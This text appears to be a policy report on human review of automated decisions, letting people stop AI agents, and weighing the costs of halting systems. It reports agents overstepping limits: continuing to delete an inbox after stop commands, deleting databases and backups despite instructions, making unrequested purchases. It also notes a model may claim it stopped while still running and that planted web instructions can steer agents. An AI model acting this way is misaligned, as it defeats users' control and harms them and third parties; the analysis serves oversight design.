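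For at least three years after the decision, the landlord has to keep records that show it complied. These may include the software version and a log of changes. It would also be useful to record when she made the request, who reviewed it, what evidence they read and whether they changed the result. Without these details the landlord could not show that a real review took place.

If the landlord ignores her, she cannot sue under the new act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time post at the state's Department of Law to implement the act in its first year. Few companies will fear the act unless complaints accumulate, but she may still have a claim under other laws, such as those on housing discrimination.

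### Where the procedure fails

A landlord can follow every step on paper without giving applicants a meaningful review. The most common worry is that the reviewer only confirms the software's answer. This can happen without bad faith, for instance if a manager expects twelve cases an hour and reading the court record takes ten minutes. If reviewers rarely reverse decisions, that is a warning sign, but the software could also usually be right. A better check is to add a few test cases with known errors, such as an eviction record matched to the wrong person, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, the human review is not meaningful.

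People who opt out may also wait much longer than everyone else. If the software answers in a minute and the human queue takes three weeks, a renter who opts out will usually lose the flat. California's ban on retaliation clearly covers a landlord who punishes people for opting out, but it may not cover one who has hired too few reviewers, even though the effect on the renter is the same. Companies should compare the waiting times of the two groups and limit the wait for human review to suit the decision, perhaps to two working days for a flat and longer for a mortgage.

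People can opt out only if they know they have the choice. A link at the bottom of a web page may meet legal requirements even if almost no applicant sees it. The company may then take a 0.1% opt-out rate as evidence that customers are happy with the software. To check, it can ask a sample of recent applicants whether they knew they could opt out. California requires opt-out methods to be easy and to involve minimal steps, but this helps only people who have found the notice.

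### What the human route costs

Companies often object that they cannot afford to offer people a human decision. In February 2025 CalChamber (2025), California's main business lobby, told the state's privacy agency that its draft rules on automated decisions, security audits and risk assessments would create "unnecessary and unreasonable burdens". It wanted the opt-out to cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. The final rules contain that limit, so part of the objection no longer applies. Whether the rest holds depends largely on how many people opt out and how long each case takes.

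If an organisation makes 100,000 decisions a year and 3% of people opt out, reviewers need to handle 3,000 cases. At 25 minutes each, these take 1,250 hours, which is less than one full-time job at perhaps 1,700 working hours a year after holidays and training. If 20% opt out, the work takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five jobs.

| Share who opt out | Cases a year | Hours at 25 minutes each | Full-time reviewers | Cost per decision, spread over all 100,000 |
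|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 1,250 | 0.7 | $0.50 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 8,333 | 4.9 | $3.33 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 41,667 | 24.5 | $16.67 |

The last column assumes that an hour of a reviewer's time costs $40, including overheads. The bottom row shows what the organisation would pay without any software. An organisation that automated a 25-minute task therefore keeps 97% of the labour it saved if 3% of people opt out, and 80% if 20% do. It is hard to call this unaffordable for decisions that people used to make by hand, and a large landlord in Colorado would have difficulty arguing from these figures that human review is not commercially reasonable.

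The sum leaves out some costs. Requests do not arrive evenly, and if a quarter of the 3,000 cases come in one month, the organisation needs more than two reviewers that month instead of one. It also needs cover for illness, a request form, training and someone to check the reviewers' work. These costs matter more to small organisations. A landlord with 2,000 applications a year and a 3% opt-out rate has only 25 hours of reviewing to do, but still needs a trained person and a working form. The landlord can probably give the job to an existing letting agent.

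The result depends most on how long each case takes. If a complicated benefits claim takes two hours to review, a 20% opt-out rate requires 40,000 hours, or more than 23 full-time reviewers. A public agency might struggle to pay for that, but a software mistake on a claim this complicated could also do a lot of damage.

For some automated decisions, a human alternative is impractical. A bank that checks 100 million card payments a year for fraud never had people doing that work. If 3% of payments needed even five minutes of human review, the bank would need almost 150 reviewers, and shoppers would have to wait at the till. Colorado excludes fraud prevention from its act, which makes sense for these checks but less sense when the software closes someone's account, since that happens far less often and a person could review each case.

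Organisations that have dismissed everyone who knew how to make the decision cannot hire an experienced underwriter for 0.7 of a full-time post at short notice. A new employee who has only the software's output to go on will tend to confirm it. Keeping one or two experienced people is much cheaper than rebuilding the skill later, but the organisation has to decide to keep them before it dismisses the rest.

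## Letting a person stop an agent that is acting for them

A person can usually stop their own AI agent by typing a word or pressing a button, but stopping it does not undo what it has already done. Suppose a man asks his agent to arrange a long weekend in Lisbon. Twenty minutes later, the agent has paid £240 for a return flight, sent a hotel a request for three nights, and asked the agent of a friend in Lisbon to propose dates for a day out. Then his sister tells him she is getting married that weekend, and he types "stop".

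| What the agent did | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Requested the hotel | He can undo it | The hotel has not answered, so he can withdraw the request for free |
| Paid for the flight | He can reverse it at a cost | The airline keeps £60 if he cancels within 24 hours, and the whole fare after that |
| Messaged the friend's agent | Final | He can send a second message, but he cannot unsend the first |

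A booking can move from one of these categories to another quickly. If the hotel accepts before his withdrawal arrives, he has a booking on the hotel's terms, which might not allow a refund. The flight becomes final the next afternoon.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by what someone can restore or compensate for afterwards, and treats this separately from how serious the action is. In the trip, the message can't be undone but is probably harmless, while the flight is reversible but still costs him £60. If he had quarrelled with the friend and wanted to visit Lisbon quietly, the message would matter more than the £60.

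### Few controls between full operation and none

The best evidence on what people can do at this point comes from Wang and colleagues, whose collection of 695 incidents includes many failed attempts to stop an agent. They searched all 3,754 records in the two archives on 17 June 2026 for the names of 98 agent products, the archives' own "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the original news reports. They dropped 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people who used or encountered it.

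They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed more than 200 incidents. But none of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of categories is fairly complete.

The study uses 12 categories of failure, and one incident can fall into several. In 81 incidents, people could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand the work to a person failed. Another category, also with 42 incidents, covers cases where the people affected could not repair the result. In 60 incidents, people saw the problem but had no time to act, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely on its own.

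Wang and colleagues conclude that products let users hand over authority but give them "almost no way to limit it". When a design tool from the software company Figma kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company disabled the whole feature because it had no narrower control. An agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw kept deleting a Meta director's Gmail inbox despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. She lost more than 200 emails before she could get to her computer and end the program there. People who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had used to instruct the agent.

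The conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the archives leave out people who paused an agent, corrected it and carried on. The incidents also go back to 2016, and some of the products have changed since then.

In some incidents, someone other than the user needed a remedy. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. A stop button on the user's phone would not have helped that member, who had never dealt with the agent.

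### Withdrawing authority and telling the people who relied on it

The law has long dealt with people who act for others. If the man in Leeds had used a human travel agent, he could have dismissed her at any time. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, lets a principal (the person an agent acts for) revoke the agent's authority even after agreeing not to, with narrow exceptions such as a power given as security for a debt. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

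Dismissing a representative does not necessarily protect the principal from what she does next. She has "apparent authority" if a third party reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that she may act for him. This can outlast her real authority, and ends only when the belief stops being reasonable. Suppose a man told a hotel in spring that his representative books all his travel, then dismissed her on Monday without telling the hotel. If she books a room on Tuesday, the hotel can probably hold him to the booking, but it could not if he had phoned on Monday to say he had dismissed her.

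A principal can also be liable for a belief he never encouraged if he knew about it and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. To be safe, a principal should therefore tell the representative and everyone who has been dealing with her.

**Software is not an agent in this legal sense.** The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. US law on electronic contracts treats the program as its user's tool.

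The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Under UETA, two programs can make a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code), no one can reject a contract solely because a program helped make it, as long as the law attributes the program's action to the person bound. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that AI agents can probably commit their users to purchases.

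Neither statute explains how a user withdraws authority from a program, so we have to rely on the comparison with a dismissed travel agent. The right to stop carries over easily, since nobody needs permission to stop using their own tool, but the rule about notice does not. A human representative loses her authority when she reads "you're dismissed." Typing "stop" to a program, however, changes little if the program keeps running. Suppose the man's agent books the hotel five minutes after he told it to stop. UETA attributes to a person what their electronic agent does, and the hotel had no way of knowing about the stop, so he would struggle to argue that the booking was not his.

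Third parties therefore get much the same protection as under agency law, but on different legal grounds. Telling them still helps the user. If he had written to the hotel before the booking arrived, he could argue that the hotel knew the booking did not come from him.

A person whose AI agent keeps acting after they tell it to stop would have a weaker remedy than someone represented by a human. A travel agent who keeps booking after her client dismisses her breaches a duty to the client, who can sue her. A program owes no duties, so the person would have to claim against the company that supplies it, under terms the company wrote.

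It is unclear how a court would treat a booking that an agent makes after someone has tried and failed to stop it. UETA's drafters expected that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, a trade-press article, warns retailers not to assume that they can enforce every purchase an AI agent makes. It adds that the extent of an agent's authority can be hard to prove afterwards, and that the retailer may bear the cost of a disputed sale in the meantime. Retailers therefore have reason to accept notice that a customer has stopped an agent.

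### Cancelling what the agent bought

US law offers little help to a buyer who has only changed his mind. UETA has a rule about errors, but it is narrower than some writers suggest. The Arizona Legislature's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever he received, and must not have benefited from it.

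Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads the rule as letting customers reverse a transaction whenever an AI agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. The drafters' official comments, however, apply it only to human mistakes, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, and leave a program's own errors to the general law of mistake.

The narrower reading fits the words of the statute better. The rule was written for someone who uses a shop's ordering program, and the man's agent was working for him when it dealt with the airline. If the agent had picked the wrong date, the rule would not cover the mistake. He might argue that the program belongs to the company that runs it, and that he mistyped the date while dealing with them. That would be a complaint against the company, and the airline could still keep his money.

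Stanford Law School advises companies that provide such agents to show customers each transaction and let them correct it before it becomes final, which is sound advice on either reading. A customer who sees the booking and leaves it unchanged has arguably accepted it.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. If the agent had bought a suitcase for the trip, the man could send it back. The right covers almost nothing else he wanted, because the directive's withdrawal rules exclude most passenger transport, including flights. Its list of exceptions, in *Consumer Information and Right of Withdrawal for Distance and Off-Premises Contracts*, also includes holiday accommodation, car rental, catering and leisure services booked for a specific date or period. According to Better Regulation's *Article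 16 Exceptions from the right of withdrawal* (2020), member states "shall not provide" the right in these cases. The UK regulations that put the directive into British law in 2013 make similar exceptions.

The travel trade has a reasonable argument for exempting dated bookings from withdrawal rights. Dolan, in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive*, describes a 2014 proposal to give some buyers of package holidays a 14-day right to withdraw. Businesses replied that travel arrangements are perishable and that their value keeps changing. A hotel that gets a room back the night before may be unable to sell it. But the exemption leaves consumers with very little protection for these bookings, which an AI agent can now make in seconds.

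For most trips, then, whether the user can cancel without losing money depends on the terms the agent accepted. He could tell the agent to choose refundable fares and rates until he has approved the whole plan. This may cost more, but a £25 surcharge would be worth paying if he has a one-in-five chance of cancelling and losing £240. He may never have seen the terms. Total Retail notes that it is unclear whether a retailer that shows its cancellation terms to an AI agent has told the consumer about them.

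### What the user should see after pressing stop

When the man in Leeds types "stop", he needs to know whether the agent has stopped, what he can no longer change, what he can still reverse, and whom he has to tell. A good notice could be very short:

> Your agent stopped at 14:20 and can no longer book, pay or send messages. It sent a message asking Inês's agent for dates, which can't be undone. You can still cancel your flight, and you'll get £180 back if you do so by 14:05 tomorrow but nothing after that. Your request to the hotel is still waiting for an answer. Do you want to withdraw it? The hotel and Inês still need to be told.

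The confirmation should come from the software that runs the agent, because a language model can write "I've stopped" while its program continues. It should also state anything still undecided, which here is the hotel request. Receiving systems that reject late actions, known as fences, make the confirmation more reliable. Users should be able to stop the agent from any device they can use to give it work.

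The list of final actions should come from a log of what the agent sent, kept where the agent cannot change it. If the only record is the agent's own summary, an agent that misunderstood the task may also describe its actions wrongly.

Stopping the agent should not cancel the bookings automatically. The man might want to move the flight to another weekend, or keep it and book the rest himself. If the control cancelled everything, he would lose £60 without having agreed to it. Each cancellation should have its own button, with the price and the deadline beside it. A refund or cancellation is a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets the old one. It can also fail, so the notice should update when the airline confirms it. Ordinary software or a link to the airline's own page is better for this than the agent, which the user may have stopped because it was making mistakes.

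If the hotel learns only that the man's agent has stopped, it may not know whether he still wants the room. He should tell the hotel that he is withdrawing the request and that any later message from the agent is not from him. Inês may also need to act, because her agent may have asked her partner's agent to keep a day free. The man's software has no record of that request, so he can only tell Inês, and her own agent needs a log that lets her trace the request further.

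### Pause, narrow, stop or undo

Users often need something milder than stopping an agent completely. An international report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. The term covers pausing, redirecting and reversing as well as stopping.

Pausing an agent keeps its plan and lets the user continue later. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that this makes people more willing to use a pause than an emergency stop, which they tend to avoid because restarting is slow and costly. Its example is emergency braking in trucks, which some drivers switch off in certain situations, increasing the risk of accidents. The paper proposes a button that interrupts the system for a set time and then turns it back on.

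Turning back on automatically suits a brake, which protects people while it is on, but an agent with someone's credit card should stay paused until the user restarts it. The airline's 24-hour refund window keeps running during a pause, and the hotel may still accept the request, so a man who pauses the agent on Tuesday and returns on Thursday could find that he has lost his refund. A pause should come with a reminder before the next deadline.

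Narrowing takes away some of the agent's powers and leaves the others. The man could stop it from paying but let it keep comparing hotels. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and found that it had bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report what it found, it would have given him a list without buying anything.

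The user can also limit an agent by requiring it to ask before acting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends approval for every action the user cannot reverse, such as a purchase or an email, and closer scrutiny of anything that affects other people. Under that rule the man would have had to approve the flight and both messages, which is a small burden for one trip. Someone whose agent asks thirty times a day will start to approve without reading, and Wang and colleagues warn that approval steps can become less effective in this way.

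A limit also has to hold when the agent ignores its instructions. Replit's agent deleted the database of a founder who had repeatedly told it to make no changes. A user who doesn't want an agent to spend money should remove its access to the card or set a limit with the bank.

Stopping the agent completely is the easiest option to understand, and it is the right choice when the user no longer trusts the agent. It can't prevent damage the agent does before the user can press the button. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, so only a limit set beforehand could have protected them.

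Undo is the control people most want after a mistake, and the hardest to provide. It works only if the original action preserved whatever is needed to reverse it. When Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's drive partition, it used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Undo can also destroy newer work. Restoring a calendar to its state before the agent changed it, for example, could erase a dentist's appointment added since. *Can You Undo It?* provides a classifier that can make an agent ask before taking the kinds of action it flags, but leaves backups and the protection of later changes to whoever deploys the agent.

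People who are worried or in a hurry should need to press only one large button, which could block every new action immediately. A notice could then let them resume the task, continue it with fewer powers, end it or reverse particular steps. Pressing the button by mistake would do very little harm as long as the user returns before the next deadline. The maker has to build the block outside the conversation with the agent and show the button wherever the user can see the agent working.

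## Weighing the cost of halting a system against the cost of letting it run

Someone who stops their own agent may lose the price of a flight, but a company that halts an agent handling a thousand tasks a day also affects the customers, staff and other software that need the results. The company has to weigh their losses against the damage the agent would do if it kept running. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop*, an article on AI in personnel departments, opens with an illustrative case in which a payroll agent starts treating valid pay changes as errors because an update to a union rule arrived late. A specialist notices the pattern six minutes before the payroll closes. Stopping the whole run could delay everyone's pay, but letting the agent continue could leave some people with the wrong pay.

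### What a halt costs

Halting the system disrupts work at once. Tasks keep arriving, so a backlog builds up (the company can estimate its size when it plans the fallback), and employees who work from the agent's output have nothing to do. Other software may also stop, waiting for a file or an approval that never comes. At restart, somebody has to check what the agent finished, what the staff did in the meantime, and whether two systems now hold different records of the same task.

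The clearest cases involve ordinary software rather than AI agents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Delta Air Lines kept cancelling flights for about five days, roughly 7,000 in all, because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the number of changes. Nobody chose this halt, so it can't be used to judge whether stopping a system is wise. But it shows that the harm from a halt depends on how long dependent systems take to catch up, which can be far longer than the original fault lasted.

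Delta sued CrowdStrike over outage losses that it put at about $500 million. Halting a system on purpose also has legal costs, and the first come from contracts. A company that has promised its clients an answer within two days may owe them compensation even if the halt was prudent. Many contracts excuse events outside a company's control, but clients will argue that the company chose to switch off its own agent. The company can easily agree with clients beforehand that a halt for safety reasons suspends the promised times.

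Legal deadlines also keep running during a halt. The Colorado landlord from the earlier example has 30 days to explain a refusal, whether or not the software that drafts the explanations is working. A deployer can ask a client for more time, but it usually can't extend a deadline set by law.

The last legal risk is lost records, since a hard stop can destroy any log kept only in the software environment where the agent runs. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* adds that people who hurry to repair the damage can destroy evidence. California requires employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for at least four years, so an employer that wipes an agent's records while cleaning up may create a second legal problem.

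Halting a system puts people at risk when it was protecting them. For example, a hospital that halts software for spotting sepsis loses its warnings until nurses take over the checks. EU law calls a protective part like this a safety component. The AI Act's definition, as amended in July 2026, covers parts meant to prevent or reduce danger and parts whose failure would endanger people or property.

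A machine can also stop in the wrong place or the wrong way. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi braked to a stop, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Stopping at the roadside is a sensible safe state after most minor collisions, but here pulling over made her injuries worse. A designer therefore can't assume that one safe state suits every emergency.

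TechTarget recommends that an agent lock itself or limit what it does if it loses contact with the controls that can stop it. This is good protection against an agent that nobody can reach, but it also means that a network fault can halt the agent, so a company that adopts it should expect some halts that it didn't order.

Published figures cover the harm done by running agents more fully than the harm done by halting them. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* cites an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 65% of organisations reported at least one AI agent incident in the previous year. The effects included data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%). Warnings about halts are mostly predictions. For example, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that triggering a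 shutdown too aggressively could cause economic harm, but he gave no case in which this had happened.

### Laws that require a stop and laws that require continuity

EU law contains duties both to stop systems and to keep them running. The AI Act focuses on stopping high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the technology of financial firms, focuses on keeping services going.

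| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that a human overseer can interrupt | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must suspend a high-risk system that they have reason to think presents a risk | The same dates |
| DORA, Article 9 | Financial firms must be able to cut network connections instantly | 17 January 2025 |
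| DORA, Articles 11 and 12 | Financial firms must keep critical functions going and have tested backups | 17 January 2025 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the ability to stop a high-risk system but doesn't specify when to stop it. According to the European Commission text, the company that puts the system on the market must build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the deployer to take. Overseers must be able to notice malfunctions and must stay aware that people tend to trust the system's output too much.

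The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend a system if it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk. This threshold is fairly low because a possible risk is enough, even if nobody has been harmed. The deployer must also inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices unsafe products, without undue delay. It must report any serious incident immediately.

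The European Commission's *Article 79* limits the term "risk" to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It takes the rest of the definition from an EU product safety regulation, which requires the danger to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A hiring tool that rejects everybody over 50 would qualify, but one that misspells candidates' names would not.

Article 26 makes no exception for a halt that would be expensive. It refers to suspending the use of the system, so a deployer that switches off only the faulty part takes a legal risk unless it can show that the rest is safe. The only concession to financial firms is that they can meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's rules on internal governance. On the plain wording, a bank must still suspend a dangerous system.

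These duties do not bind deployers yet. The EU had planned to apply them from 2 August 2026 but postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation, published in the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool sold in 2026 could therefore stay outside both articles for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A separate law now covers AI in machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to it by August 2028.

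DORA, the EU's law on digital operational resilience in finance, has applied since 17 January 2025 (Bundesbank, *BAIT / DORA Supervisory requirements for IT and digital operational resilience*). It covers banks, insurers and investment firms, among others (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*). Firms must ensure the continuity of their "critical or important functions", analyse how a severe disruption would affect them, and test their continuity plans at least once a year (Council of the EU, 2022). All but the smallest firms must also keep spare capacity (Council of the EU, 2022). If outside companies provide technology services that support these functions, firms also need a strategy for leaving the supplier (Springlex, 2022, an unofficial reprint of EU financial law).

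DORA's duty applies to a function, such as making payments, rather than to the software that performs it, so a bank that halts its AI system and has staff approve payments by hand is complying. DORA also requires some of the same preparation as the AI Act, since firms must build networks whose connections they can cut instantly to stop a problem from spreading.

In December 2025 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, published *Orientierungshilfe KI*, which explains how DORA applies to AI. It warns that the failure of an AI system can have serious consequences for a financial firm, and advises firms to include AI in their continuity plans according to how critical it is. PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* notes that the guidance is expressly non-binding, though firms that BaFin supervises have good reason to follow it. BaFin's advice on redundancy needs care, because a second copy of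 the same model in another data centre protects a bank from a power cut but will make the same mistakes as the first. If a bank halts a model because of its bad decisions, it needs a different system or process as the fallback.

The duties conflict when a firm has no such fallback. Suppose that in 2028 a bank finds that its credit-scoring system has been marking down applicants with foreign surnames, and the bank no longer employs anyone who can assess a loan. Article 26 would require the bank to suspend the system, and DORA would require it to keep lending if lending is a critical function. The bank can't cite DORA to justify continued discrimination, because Article 26 contains no exception for DORA. It would have to suspend the system and explain to its financial supervisor why it had no other way to lend.

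Similar continuity duties exist outside finance. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, for example, requires larger organisations in energy, transport and health care to plan for business continuity. But most AI agents are neither high-risk under the AI Act nor part of a critical function, so their deployers have to decide for themselves when halting them is worthwhile.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a travel insurer uses an agent to settle 1,000 claims a day. The agent settles some incorrectly, and each error costs $400 on average to find, correct and compensate. If the insurer halts the agent, its staff can handle 40% of the claims, at $6 more per claim than the agent. The other 60% wait, and each waiting claim costs $12 in phone calls, complaints and late-payment charges.

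The insurer should halt the agent when the error rate multiplied by the cost per error exceeds the cost of halting per claim. Halting costs 0.4 × $6 + 0.6 × $12 = $9.60 per claim. Dividing this by the $400 cost per error gives a break-even error rate of 2.4%. At that rate, the agent makes 24 errors a day, which cost $9,600, the same as halting it for a day.

Staff make mistakes too. If they get 1% of their claims wrong, the cost of halting rises by 0.4 × 0.01 × $400 = $1.60 per claim, to $11.20, and the break-even rate rises to 2.8%. Leaving out staff errors would lead the insurer to halt the system too early.

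The result also depends on the fallback and on how long the halt lasts. The table assumes that staff get 1% of claims wrong and that the cost of a waiting claim rises from $12 to $30 after several days.

| Fallback | Break-even rate at first | Break-even rate after several days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Staff handle 40% of claims | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Staff handle all claims | 2.5% | 2.5% |

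On the first day the size of the fallback hardly matters, so even an insurer with no spare staff can justify a short halt to find out what is wrong. After several days, though, an insurer without a fallback would do better to restart an agent that gets 7% of claims wrong, while one whose staff can handle every claim could keep that agent off indefinitely. Since the break-even rate changes, the insurer should recalculate it every day or so.

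Some costs come as a lump sum. Suppose the insurer owes a partner $20,000 if the halt lasts more than a day, and the agent is getting 5% of claims wrong. Errors would cost $20,000 a day and the halt costs $11,200 a day, so halting saves $8,800 a day. Covering the $20,000 payment takes three days of savings, so a halt of more than a day is worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise continue for at least three days.

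An average can also hide a fault that affects only one type of task. If claims in foreign currencies make up a tenth of the total and the agent gets 15% of them wrong, but only 1% of the others, its overall error rate is 2.4%, and the rule would let it run. But staff could take over the 100 foreign-currency claims a day for $600, plus about $400 for the one error they would probably make, and prevent agent errors costing $6,000. The insurer should apply the rule to each type of claim and halt only those that fail it. TechTarget similarly advises against a complete hard stop for slight data drift or an unexpected computing bill.

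Financial firms can record such a figure in their recovery plans. *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (Springlex, 2024), part of DORA's technical rules, requires these plans to state the conditions that activate them. BaFin also recommends thresholds and warning signs for AI systems that support critical functions. A figure that the firm works out in advance will usually be better than one it works out during an incident, when the people who bought the system may be keen to keep it running.

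### Where the rule fails

Deployers often don't have a reliable error rate to use in this calculation. If a reviewer checks 100 random claims and finds two errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. If break-even is 2.8%, that range is too wide to show whether the error rate is above or below it. The reviewer would have to check about 110 random claims and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.8%. Some deployers can't draw such a sample because they can't reliably identify the system's work. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, from March 2026, 68% of organisations said they could not clearly tell the actions of AI agents from those of people.

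Past error rates are also unreliable if the agent or its inputs have changed. An agent that made almost no mistakes last year may make many after an update. An attacker can also choose an agent's errors by planting instructions on a web page it reads, such as orders to make payments. A rough estimate of the chance that the error rate has risen can still help. If the insurer's agent normally gets 1% of claims wrong but might now be getting 10% wrong, halting is cheaper once the chance of the higher rate exceeds one in five.

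The average cost of an error stops being informative when some errors cause irreversible harm. Suppose one error in 10,000 costs the insurer $2 million, for example because the agent publishes customers' medical records. This adds $200 to the average cost of an error and, if staff are just as likely to make such a mistake, lowers the break-even rate from 2.8% to 2%. But a review of 500 past errors would have only about a 5% chance of including one, so the insurer would probably leave it out of the calculation. The insurer also couldn't undo a death or a leak of someone's medical history at any price.

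Deployers tend to leave out costs that fall on other people. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer may spend $400 on the complaint while the traveller is left with a $3,600 hospital bill. If the insurer counted the full $4,000, the break-even rate would fall from 2.8% to 0.64%. But travellers also suffer when their claims sit unread. If each delay costs them and the insurer $100 in total instead of $12, the rate goes back up to about 2%. The answer depends heavily on figures the insurer has to guess and has a financial interest in guessing low. Article 26 avoids this problem by leaving the deployer's costs out of the decision when health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk.

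Errors that spread are an exception to the rule because they become more expensive to fix with time. An agent that enters a wrong exchange rate in a shared database affects every program that reads it, and those programs pass on wrong results. If the number of affected records doubles every hour, an error that costs $400 to fix now will cost $12,800 in five hours. Software can also repeat a mistake very quickly. In 2012, a faulty program lost the US trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

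In all of these cases the deployer should order a hard stop without doing the calculation first. If the insurer stops its agent for two hours of an eight-hour day and finds nothing wrong, it loses about $2,800. The cost of wrongly letting the agent run has no such limit, and it grows while people argue about the figures. Draining the system is not enough when the work itself is faulty.

The argument for stopping first assumes that a halt loses only money and time, so it doesn't apply to a system that keeps a patient breathing or a vehicle on the road. Stopping such a system abruptly can do harm as irreversible as the system's own error. People should take over these functions as the system stops, and the deployer's main mistake would be failing to arrange this before putting the system into use. If nobody is ready to take over, the least bad option may be to take away every power the system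 doesn't need to keep people safe and have someone watch it until help arrives.

Deployers also need a working way to stop their systems, and many don't seem to have one. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it benefits from alarming figures, but a company can easily run a drill to check whether it can shut down its own agents.

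The same calculation helps the deployer decide whether to restart an agent that has been stopped. The insurer can test the agent on recent claims without letting it pay or refuse any of them, and have staff check a random sample of its answers to estimate its error rate. If the fault involved the kind of harm that justified the hard stop, the insurer also needs to have found and fixed the cause, even if the error rate is low.

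## Preparing a backup before the system goes live

Under the break-even rule, an organisation can justify keeping a faulty AI system off for much longer if something else can do the work. The deployer should build a fallback before the system goes live, while the people who used to do the work are still there and remember how. The deployer lists its AI systems and what depends on them, sets the longest acceptable interruption for each task, chooses a fallback, gives it staff, access and data, and then rehearses the switch.

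Suppose a city benefits office plans to give an agent 1,000 cases a day. The agent will approve emergency payments, decide new claims, update records when someone moves or changes jobs, and send reminder letters.

### List the systems and what depends on them

Each entry on the list should state what the system may do, whose model it runs on, which account it logs in with, where its data comes from, who owns it and who depends on its output. Finding out who depends on the output takes the most work, because the people who bought the system may not know. The office can ask each team that receives the output what they would do if it stopped arriving tomorrow. Call-centre staff might say they read the system's case notes, but the nightly payment run matters more because, without a new list of approvals, it could pay nobody or pay yesterday's list again.

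Many organisations could not write this list today. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and 82% said they had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year. Its headline describes these organisations as having unknown agents now, but the figure counts past discoveries, which also depend on how hard a company searches. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's page for the full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% clearly document what their agents are for, but only 19% are highly confident that they fully retire agents.

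The Cloud Security Alliance published three more surveys on agents within a few months: one for the identity company Strata (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), and *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

| Sponsor | Respondents | Survey dates | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
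| Token Security | 418 | January 2026 | 82% discovered unknown agents; 65% had an agent incident; 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |
| Aembit | 228 | January 2026 | 43% run agents on shared service accounts; 31% let them use a person's identity |
| Zenity | 445 | September and November 2025 | 47% had a security incident involving an agent; 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents have a defined owner |
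| Strata Identity | 285 | September and October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time inventory of agents |

The sponsors all sell software for controlling agents, and each paid for its survey and helped write the questions. The figures are therefore better evidence that the problem is common than of exactly how common it is. The 65% and 47% figures probably differ partly because one survey asked about security incidents and the other about agent incidents in general.

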